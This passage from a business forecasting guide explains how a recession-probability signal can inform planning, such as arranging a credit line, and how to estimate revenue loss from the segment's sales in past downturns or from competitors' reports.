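As with the GDP scenarios, the signal may be more useful for planning than as an input to the forecast. A 40% chance of losing 11% of revenue could justify arranging a credit line or delaying a large order of parts. To estimate the loss, the team can look up how far the segment's sales fell in 2001 and 2008–09. If its own records don't go back that far, the annual reports of competitors that sell similar machines probably do.
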